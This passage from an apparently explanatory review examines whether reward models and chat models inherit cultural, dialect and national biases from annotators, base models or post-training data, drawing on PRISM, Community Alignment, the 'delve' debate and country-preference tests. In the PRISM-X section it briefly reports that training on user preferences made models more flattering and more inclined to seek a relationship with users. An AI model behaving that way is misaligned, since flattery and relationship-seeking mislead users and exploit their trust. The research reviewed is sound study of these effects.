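The researchers also edited some answers to see what affected the scores. In the better reward models, changing an answer's cultural content moved the score more than rewording the answer or removing the name of the culture. In the weaker ones, those surface changes mattered more. Such a model could reward an answer for mentioning Japan even if what it says about Japan is wrong.

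Li and colleagues instead compared nine reward models with the choices of real people in PRISM, a dataset in which users around the world rated chatbots' answers. Depending on the model, agreement was 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points higher in the best-matched region than in the worst-matched one. Differences between regions were significant for eight of the nine models. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best- and worst-matched of ten regions, and people in different regions asked about different things, which may also have contributed.

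Their other test is weaker. They asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as someone from each region, then scored its answers. "American" answers averaged −5.30 and "African" ones −5.92. The difference could come from how GPT-4o portrays Africans, since no Africans wrote the answers.

### What a biased score proves about annotators

A reward model that scores American phrasing higher may have learned this from annotators. It may instead have learned to penalize spelling mistakes, which is reasonable, and then treated an unfamiliar dialect as mistakes. The bias could also come from another AI model, since some preference datasets contain a model's choices instead of people's. Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models do worse on African American Language partly because preference datasets contain so little of it. That would be a problem with the choice of texts, even if every label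 were fair.

The base model is another possible source of bias. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle found that nine base models all predicted text in African American Language less well than the same text in standard English. On average, they gave each word or word fragment a little over half the probability they gave in the standard English version. A reward model built on one of them starts with that difference.

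Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that value differences between base models can survive preference training. They built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings, then used them to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The same difference appeared in the base models' probabilities before any preference training.

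More preference data narrowed the gap. In these experiments, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With reward models built on Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. The experiments didn't cover dialect or nationality, but they show that a reward model's values don't have to come from its annotators.

Preference labels matter too. Li and colleagues point to two reward models built on the same Mistral base but trained on different preference data. Agreement varied between regions by 8.1 points for one model and 5.1 for the other. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Christian and colleagues, because the developers may also have trained the two models differently.

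*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), an earlier study of seven reward models, also gives reason for caution about inferring annotators' views from scores. On questions from US opinion surveys, the models' scores best matched the views of people from the American South with less formal education. The annotators probably did not fit that description, since the early projects that described their annotators mostly reported highly educated people.

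To separate the two sources, researchers could collect labels for the same pairs of answers from annotators in two countries, then train reward models on each set of labels from each of two base models. Here are invented results for the reward gap between American and Indian phrasing, with positive numbers favouring American:

| | Labels from American annotators | Labels from Indian annotators |
|---|---|---|
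| Base model 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Base model 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Changing either the annotators or the base model moves the gap by 0.4. Someone who found a gap of 0.5 in a single reward model could not tell whether it came from American annotators or from a base model that already leaned American.

The experiment would need a common scale for the rewards and several training runs per cell to show how much the gap varies by chance. It should also include a control set of comparisons in which both answers use the same phrasing. The labels on these comparisons contain no direct information about American or Indian English, so a gap that remains after training on them probably comes from the base model.

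A cheaper check is to show the annotators pairs of answers that differ only in phrasing and count their choices. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 60-40 preference from an even split. If the annotators split evenly and the reward model still scores one phrasing higher, the developer should look for the cause in the base model or the rest of the training data.

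## Collecting preferences from many countries

If annotators' preferences can shape a reward model, recruiting from more countries is an obvious remedy for a narrow pool of annotators. Two large public datasets contain preferences from people in many countries. Experiments with them suggest that wider recruitment has less effect than one might hope, partly because annotators can only choose between the answers they are shown.

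### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the crowdwork website Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They recruited 300 people each from Britain and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 separate national studies, balanced by gender where possible. The sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

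Most participants held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. In each, they wrote an opening message, rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

Because participants chose their own topics, a difference in ratings between two countries could simply reflect what people in each country asked about. Kirk and colleagues therefore studied topic choice separately, sorting opening messages into 22 topics and testing whether region of birth, age, gender, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised each one. About 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, Americans asked about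 abortion more often than people from any other region.

People from different groups still raised many of the same topics. Among clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people had all asked whether God exists. People within such clusters preferred different answers, so differences in topic cannot explain all the disagreement.

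To compare preferences, the researchers ranked the models by how often each one's answers beat the others', using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type. Some models moved a long way when only one region's ratings counted:

- PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US.
- Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia.
- Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

Some of this movement is noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, and the 900 or so people recruited outside Britain and the US were spread over several regions. The fair baseline would be random groups the same size as each region's, like the random panels that Lee and colleagues used for hate speech. Balancing the types of conversation also leaves differences in topic within each type, and topic affects the rankings. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects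 and badly in unguided chat, while Claude 2 did the reverse. The evidence that culture affects PRISM's ratings is similarly shaky, since in Saakyan and colleagues' re-analysis it depended on how they grouped the countries.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of annotators choosing one model for everybody. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse, which is not visible in the average. No choice pleased most people, and even the most popular model in the US was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three random rivals, compared with 25% by chance.

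### When all the answers are alike

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If none of the replies on offer mentions religion, the annotators' preference can't be inferred from their choices, however many annotators there are. Similarly, a choice between two answers that both use the spelling "color" can't show whether an annotator prefers "colour".

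In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' answers are. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. Most sets of four included answers written to differ on one of the two dimensions of the World Values Survey map, traditional versus secular values or survival versus self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place the answers on those dimensions.

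People's choices were spread across the map in every country. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell in the secular, self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of people's positions. When a model wrote four independent answers to a request, at least one was traditional for 15% of requests on average, and at least one reflected survival values for 30%.

The comparison exaggerates how much people differ, because each person's position is based on very few choices. A typical participant saw about seven requests per dimension. The main analysis also dropped every choice of the fourth answer, an ordinary Llama reply that Americans picked 61% of the time. That leaves about three choices per dimension for a typical American. Someone choosing at random among the other three answers would land away from the middle of the scale about three times in four. The models' positions are averages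 over many more requests, so they scatter less. But the shortage of traditional answers comes from a direct count and does not depend on this comparison.

The survey also complicates the case for grouping people by country. On these everyday requests, people within each country differed on the values that separate countries in the World Values Survey, but the countries themselves differed little on those values. However, preference for Llama's ordinary reply ranged from 61% in the US to 35% in India, with 53% in Italy, 51% in France and 45% in Brazil. Translation could explain part of this variation, because all the answers were originally in English.

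Zhang and colleagues tested how the lack of variety affects training. They took PRISM's opening messages, had GPT-4o play an annotator who always preferred one kind of value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models did little better than chance when compared with the untrained ones on that value, because the answers rarely differed on it, even though they came from 21 different models.

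The researchers' remedy was simply to ask a single Llama model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of requests with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Independent sampling would need about 23 answers per request to do the same, assuming every answer was equally likely to be traditional. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat those without fine-tuning roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so this shows that the models learned to match GPT-4o's judgments of which answers fit each value, which may differ from what a traditional person would want.

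The researchers used the same method to build Community Alignment, a dataset in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

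The shared prompts make countries much easier to compare. When ten or more people judge the same answers to the same message, differences in their judgments cannot come from what they chose to discuss.

### Whether opinions leak through neutral conversations

More worryingly, annotators might pass on opinions they never expressed. A model trained on Chilean annotators' choices about recipes and travel might, in theory, shift towards Chilean views on religion. A small experiment described in two forum posts tested this with PRISM.

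The researchers took about 600 pairs of answers from annotators in each of four countries (the US, Britain, Chile and Mexico), using only unguided conversations. They used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, one on each country's pairs. They then gave all four models the multiple-choice questions in GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in many countries answered international surveys. They scored how closely each model's probabilities matched each country's answers, with 1 being a perfect match.

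All four models matched American and British opinion best, scoring about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. None reliably favoured its own annotators' country. The British-trained model matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the Chilean-trained one did.

The experiment's summary measure was each model's score for its own country minus its average score for the other three. The results were +0.022 for the US, +0.021 for Britain, −0.016 for Mexico and −0.033 for Chile, and all four margins of error included zero. This measure is flawed because some countries are easier for every model to match. Four identical models that scored 0.74 for the US and Britain, 0.72 for Mexico and 0.70 for Chile would show "advantages" of +0.02, +0.02, −0.01 and −0.03. Comparing different models on the same country avoids this problem, and it shows no pattern of models scoring higher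 on their own country either.

The researchers also looked for differences in style between the American-trained and British-trained models, using 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts. Three of 22 features differed reliably. The American-trained model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained one used more question marks. All three differences were small, and about one of the 22 features would appear to differ reliably by chance. A classifier using these features identified the model correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American".

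So the result is null for opinions and close to null for style. It doesn't rule out leakage in general, since 600 pairs may be too few to shift even a small model's opinions. A positive result would have been hard to interpret, because the four groups of annotators had chosen their own topics. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO can transmit a trait through preference pairs that look unrelated to it, but an algorithm had selected those pairs for that purpose, and nobody has shown that ordinary annotators' choices do the same.

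### Averaging, weighting or separating

A developer who has varied labels on varied answers still has to decide how to combine the labels. The developer can count every label equally, give some groups' labels more weight, or train a model for each group.

Suppose 100 annotators choose between a secular and a religious reply to the bereaved user. Of the 80 in country A, 70% prefer the secular reply, and of the 20 in country B, 90% prefer the religious one. The table shows how many people get the reply they prefer if each model always gives the reply most of its annotators prefer.

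| Method | Reply | Suits people in A | Suits people in B | Suits all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | Secular for all | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Each country counts equally | Religious for all | 30% | 90% | 42% |
| Separate models | Secular in A, religious in B | 70% | 90% | 74% |

Country B's preference is more consistent than the other country's, but it is lost when the labels are simply averaged. The pooled labels favour the secular reply by 58 to 42, and preference training would exaggerate that lead. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would not change the expected split.

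Weighting the countries differently only changes which people get the reply they didn't want. Once country B has more than a third of the total weight, the religious reply wins, which most people in country A didn't want. Separate models do best here, but they still give 26 people the reply they didn't want. These include 24 of the 42 people who wanted the religious reply, because they live in country A, where the local model would not give it.

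How developers combine labels can matter more than whose labels they collect. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts, then trained models on different subsets of the ratings. The group differences they report are by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, not country. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Changing the method of aggregation had a larger effect:

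| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 24.2 |
| Average rating | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| Only items with full agreement | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. The strictest method also had less data, because it discarded the 85% of items that people disagreed about. But averaging did much better than majority voting while using no more items, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. A method could also lower toxicity without serving minorities, or the reverse.

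### For and against a model for each country

The main argument for separate models, as in the invented example, is that no single answer suits two groups that want opposite things. The practical results are modest. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on PRISM data from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. A small general-purpose reward model predicted people's choices correctly 58.6% of the time, on average. Further training on each country's own data raised that to 62.1%, and the paper's best method reached 63.4%. With a larger and better starting model, the corresponding figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and 63.0%, a smaller gain.

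Even the larger gain may have little to do with country. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on all seven countries' data together, so the improvement could come from learning what PRISM's conversations are like.

The method of Oh and colleagues can also discount the minority preferences it is meant to protect. It gives less weight to choices that the general model scores far below the rejected answer, on the theory that these are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. With the default setting, a choice scored two points below the rejected answer counts about a seventh as much as one scored above it. This keeps out noise, which was a reasonable concern because training only on choices that conflicted with the general model's scores gave an average accuracy of 46.9%, worse than guessing. But those scores would not distinguish a minority's most distinctive preferences from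 errors.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) replaced annotators with survey respondents. Language models turned the answers of 100 people per country into invented dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each model moved closer to its country's profile in a different survey, with errors falling by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). People in India and Japan judged the trained model's replies more typical of their country than the original model's in just over 70% of comparisons. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance.

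The five models remained much more alike than the five countries, with only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, so part of the improvement may be a shift that all five share. Supervised training on only the preferred replies kept 30% of the variation. Training on Community Alignment brought a model somewhat closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's, even though the dataset included more data from Brazil.

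In the test with human judges, the judges also chose which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in the country, and a stereotype can score well on that question. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that defaults to its country's average risks stereotyping the user. They also note that training a model to reflect a country's values faithfully would reproduce views such as the belief that men have more right to a job than women. Oh and colleagues add that national averages can hide minorities within a country, and that the same methods could produce propaganda tailored to a region.

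*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best test of what separating preferences adds, separated them by individual. Two years after PRISM, it brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on the participant's own past ratings, one was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, one was given a written description of the participant, and one was generic. People preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personal model beat the pooled one by only a small margin. Training on these preferences also made models wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

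Tailoring a model to the individual adds so little that tailoring it to the individual's country is unlikely to add much more, at least with data like PRISM's. But the small margin does not prove that people want the same things. PRISM has few comparisons per person, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that PRISM's answers are too similar to reveal some of the preferences that divide people. Repeating the test with Community Alignment's more varied answers would help separate these explanations.

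For now, a single model trained on a broad pool of people and a deliberately varied set of answers looks like the better default. Separate national models make more sense where laws or public norms differ by country. Elsewhere, a model can ask users what they prefer. The returning PRISM participants were more favourable to systems that let them state their preferences than to systems that guess from demographics or past chats. Asking would also let the 24 people in country A who wanted the religious reply get it.

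## What changes between a base model and its chat version

In the experiments with PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers knew the countries of the people whose preferences they used. For most chat models, nobody outside the company that made the model knows who the annotators were. Researchers can still compare a chat model with its base model. If a behavior appears only in the chat model, something in post-training either created it or brought it out.

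Post-training usually starts with worked examples and continues with preference labels, both of which can come from people or other AI models. It often includes safety training and follows rules set by the company. An annotator's country can affect the examples they write and the answers they choose, but a habit the chat version gains in post-training can also come from model-generated data, safety training or company rules.

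### Who put "delve" into ChatGPT

The best-known claim about annotators' countries concerns the word "delve". For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts from summaries of real ones. The model used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with about 0.3 times per million in medical abstracts written by people.

In an April 2024 Guardian newsletter, reproduced in AOL's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, the journalist Alex Hern argued that chatbots picked up the word "delve" from feedback workers during training. He wrote that companies send this work to English-speaking countries where labour is cheap, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US. The newsletter gives no figures for Nigerian usage and mentions no Nigerian annotators. The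 only worker it describes is a former content moderator in Kenya.

The claim is true only if Africans use or like "delve" more than other people do, African annotators wrote or chose answers for ChatGPT, and training on their work made the model use the word more. The evidence differs for each of these conditions.

#### Whether "delve" is especially African

In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked how often "delve into" appears in a large collection of online news. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence does not support Hern's claim.

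The check is less decisive than that. Hern compared Nigeria with England and the US, and Nigerians could use the phrase much less than Malaysians and still use it more than people in either of those countries. News also differs from business English. And the phrase's frequency across the whole collection rose from at most 1.69 per million words in 2018–2022 to 4.68 in 2023. This is probably because journalists had started using chatbots, so recent figures for a country partly reflect how much its journalists use AI.

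Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English and found no variety of English in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. But most of the corpus's national collections contain only about a million words, and the forms of "delve" together appear about four times per million words in ordinary English news text. If a Nigerian collection had eight uses and a British one four, the difference could easily be chance.

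Anecdotal evidence suggests that Nigerians use "delve". When the American investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that the word in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians, several of whom Ugwuanyi quotes, replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots. Their replies show that Graham's rule would mistake some people's own writing for ChatGPT's, but not that Nigerians use "delve" more than Indians or Malaysians do.

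#### Where OpenAI's annotators came from

OpenAI described its annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, mostly people living in the US or Southeast Asia. They wrote worked examples and ranked the model's answers. Nineteen of them completed a voluntary survey, which gives these nationalities:

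| Nationality | Share |
|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each |

The InstructGPT survey's respondents included one Zimbabwean and no Nigerians or Kenyans. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had a similar survey with 21 respondents, 30% of them Filipino. About half the InstructGPT contractors did not answer, and OpenAI may have hired different people for ChatGPT, so Africans could have done more of the work than the survey suggests. But the only published figures show more Filipinos and Bangladeshis than Nigerians.

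According to TIME, Richard Mathenge and dozens of other Kenyans at the outsourcing company Sama spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse so that ChatGPT would learn not to repeat such material. Sorting toxic text into categories gave them no opportunity to reward the chatbot for writing "delve".

The InstructGPT paper also suggests that the annotators' choices were not purely their own. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and selected contractors partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' rankings. A Filipino contractor who passed that test had shown that they could judge answers much as OpenAI's staff did.

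#### Whether feedback spreads such words

There is better evidence that post-training is involved. Juzek and Ward measured how unpredictable human and ChatGPT-written abstracts were to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For the base model, the two kinds were about equally unpredictable (1.62 for human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's). Both were more predictable for the chat version, especially ChatGPT's (1.05 for human text and 0.89 for ChatGPT's). So post-training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, although the test measures that style as a whole, not just a few words.

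A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), counted words directly. The base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model each continued 9,853 medical abstracts from their first halves. The chat version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base version used it 4 times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51 in the chat version. The 0.6 represents about one use in 2.3 million words, so the published increase of 8,342% is not meaningful, but an increase from about one use to more than a hundred is not chance.

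Of the 814 words that the chat version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more frequent in the chat version's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Of 32 words that other researchers had listed as typical of chatbots, 28 were more frequent in the chat version.

Juzek and Ward then imitated the feedback stage. They had the chat version write hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and scored each abstract by how many of the words the chat version overuses it contained. They selected 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length, one with a high score and one with a low score. They then used Prolific to recruit 400 participants from English-speaking countries in the Global South, with 90% of participants in Africa, and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred.

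After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained. People chose the abstract with more of the chatbot's words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every choice as independent, even though there were only 30 pairs of abstracts and each person judged up to 20 of them.

Their other analysis allows for this and gives a weaker result. It estimates the same preference, 0.524, which they report differs overwhelmingly from zero. The relevant comparison is with 0.5, the score expected if people chose at random. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors from 0.5 (p of roughly 0.13). The data are compatible with anything from 49% to 56%.

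A preference that small could still matter if it is real, because training on preference labels can greatly amplify it. InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from its starting model had a weight of 0.02. With that weight, a 52.4% preference would in the ideal case multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 120. But the participants chose between whole abstracts containing many such words, so the preference for any one word would be smaller.

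The word "nuanced" is a problem for the theory. It had the largest increase of any word in the chat version, yet people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Perhaps people had learned to associate the word with AI. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards, and it comes from only a few pairs.

Their 2024 study had a similar result for "delve" itself. 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without typical chatbot words. They showed no significant preference overall, but when the first sentence contained a form of "delve", about 58% chose the other abstract (p = 0.023). The participants may also have learned to be suspicious of the word. The researchers had told GPT-3.5 to include particular words, which could have made those abstracts worse for other reasons.

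#### Feedback and country are separate claims

Neither experiment supports the link to a country. Participants in the 2025 study were mostly African and chose the wordier abstracts 52.4% of the time, but none were from the US or Britain. Americans might have chosen them just as often, in which case Africans' preferences would explain nothing. The researchers had also removed every abstract containing "delve" or 20 other notorious words, so the study did not test "delve", the word at the centre of the claim.

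Juzek and Ward leave open whether their participants' choices reflect age, location, dialect or the task. Almost all the words the model overuses were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and annotators tend to be young, so the model may have learned a young person's vocabulary. Another possibility is that tired annotators treat impressive words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. Annotators in the United States might do this as readily as annotators in Nigeria.

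ChatGPT's vocabulary has also changed in ways that a stable national preference for certain words would not predict. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have intervened, or its annotators may have tired of "delve".

A direct test would show the same pairs, including some with "delve", to people of similar ages in Nigeria, India and the US.

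Worked examples are another possible cause of the overused words that have been linked to preference labels. Juzek and Ward assumed that worked examples were not known to cause overused words, but Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, has since found that they can have a large effect on word choice. Asked to "pick a word", 105 chat models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training. In three such series, training on worked examples produced the largest shift towards the answers that most models give. "Serendipity" also first appeared at this stage. Later preference training and reinforcement learning changed little.

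This result comes from single-word answers, so it may not apply to essays, and "delve" may have a different history. Even so, the result makes it risky to attribute a chat model's vocabulary to people choosing between answers. Annotators could still be responsible if they wrote the examples the model learned from, as they did for InstructGPT, but many newer models learn from examples that other models wrote.

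### Dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models at different stages of training. All were small versions of Llama 2 or Mistral from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The study is still useful because, for most of the models, it separates the effects of training on worked examples from those of preference training.

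#### A gap between Englishes

The dialect test used transcripts of a guessing game that people played in the US, India and Nigeria. One player describes a secret word without using certain words, and the other guesses. Ryan and colleagues cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model to supply it.

The base models were bad at this in every dialect. Llama got about 5% correct and Mistral about 8%. Worked examples helped with all three dialects, but most with American English. The table gives the gains in percentage points for two chat models built from the same Mistral base.

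| Model after worked examples | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before post-training to as much as 17.1 points after it. Preference training added little. It produced a significant further gain for American English in the Zephyr model but no significant change in Starling.

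The models' training histories make it unlikely that human feedback introduced this gap, although people sometimes cite it as an example of such bias. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the preference labels for three of the four finished chat models (Zephyr, Starling and Tülu 2). The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences, but Meta did not release the version trained only on worked examples, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated. Mistral SFT learned from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT generated, so no person chose an answer or wrote an example for it. Its American and Indian gains still differed by 14 points. Annotators could have influenced that difference only indirectly, through their earlier work on ChatGPT.

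The gap may have existed before post-training. A model that gets 8% of the answers right has little room to do worse in one dialect than another. Suppose a base model can interpret 60% of the American clues and 40% of the Indian ones, but usually doesn't infer that the task is to name the secret word. It would score badly on both, and worked examples that taught it only how to play the game would then reveal the existing 20-point gap. The games also differed, since players in each country gave their own clues, and some of those probably relied on local knowledge.

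#### Other languages

The results for nine languages, including Arabic and Telugu, show how much the content of the worked examples matters. Post-training improved scores on a multiple-choice reading test in most languages and lowered none significantly, although the developers were trying to build English chatbots.

When the models had to find an answer in a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to what each model was trained on. About 13% of Tülu's worked examples were in languages other than English, mostly because the developers had included conversations that users around the world had shared online, while Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English. All four chat models got worse in Bengali. Tülu's examples included 71 pieces of Bengali text, and Zephyr's included none.

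This explanation fits the pattern well, though nobody tested it by retraining a model without the other languages. It also doesn't involve annotators' preferences. Users who happened to write to a chatbot in Korean or Spanish seem to have improved Tülu's abilities in other languages more than the people hired to judge its answers did.

#### Agreement with national opinion

To study opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the survey collection used in the small PRISM experiment, and compared models' probabilities with national answers in much the same way. Pollsters had asked these questions in the US, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. The table shows, in percentage points, how much better Llama matched American opinion than opinion in three other countries. A negative figure means Llama matched the other country better.

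| American lead over | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models changed in similar ways, and all of them went from matching Nigeria better than the US to matching the US better. The US lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

Llama 2 Chat is the only model here trained on people's preferences, so its annotators may have contributed to its shift. But the models trained on GPT-4's preferences shifted too, so human preference labels were not necessary for the effect. Some of the early match with Nigeria could also be misleading. A base model that can't interpret a question tends to spread its probability over all the answers, which makes it look most like whichever country is most evenly divided.

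Another result shows how weakly a preference can pass from one stage to the next. Ryan and colleagues had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). The reward model had learned this preference from GPT-4's labels, so a reward model can acquire an American view of the world without American annotators.

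Yet the chat model trained with that reward model kept a ranking of countries close to that of the Mistral base. This is probably because few prompts in preference training asked for opinions about countries, so the reward model's ranking rarely affected the training. Finding a bias in the labels or the reward model is therefore not enough to show that users of the chat model will see it.

### Taking sides between countries

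Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for a more direct kind of national bias by examining whose side a model takes in a dispute. They tested the base and chat versions of seven small open models. Three came from Western companies (Mistral from France, Llama 3 from Meta and Gemma 4 from Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and Zhipu's GLM 4).

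#### Swapped roles and paired questions

Each test item describes a dispute, with blanks for the names of two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A says the entry was a navigation error, and B says it was deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably, (A) or (B).

The researchers ran every item twice, with the countries swapped. In one version, the other country shoots down China's aircraft, and in the second, China shoots down the other country's. Averaging the two results removes any general tendency to favor the side that was shot at or to choose the first option.

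The scores are the log-odds of choosing one country over the other. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Suppose a model leans towards option A by 1.0, whichever country that is, and towards China by 0.5. Its score for China is 1.5 when China is option A and −0.5 when China is option B, because the lean towards A then counts against China. Averaging the two scores cancels the lean towards A and leaves 0.5, the model's true preference for China.

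Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted *less* justifiably, to catch models that pick China simply because the word "China" is likely to follow this kind of text. Swapping would not catch these. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second, while one that chooses China both times is responding to the word. Bladon and Bent kept the 31 of their 79 items on which the answer reversed in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. The effects were in the same direction under a looser rule that kept 75 items.

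#### Qwen and the other six

Qwen's base version scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is not significantly different from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, equivalent to choosing China about 95% of the time. According to Bladon and Bent, the base model was trained mainly on Chinese text. If that text were enough to make the model favour China, the base version should have had a clearly positive score.

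| Chinese-made model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models all moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. So six of the seven families, all except Yi, moved towards their maker's side, if "side" means China or the West. Yi's score was hard to interpret because its chat version tends to begin its answer with a bracket. Yi appeared to fit the pattern until Bladon and Bent corrected for this.

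Six out of seven families is weak evidence for a general rule. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each change gives p = 0.032. GLM may not belong among the six, because its base version behaves differently from the others and its maker may already have trained it on instructions. Without GLM, five of six families fit, and the first test gives p = 0.22.

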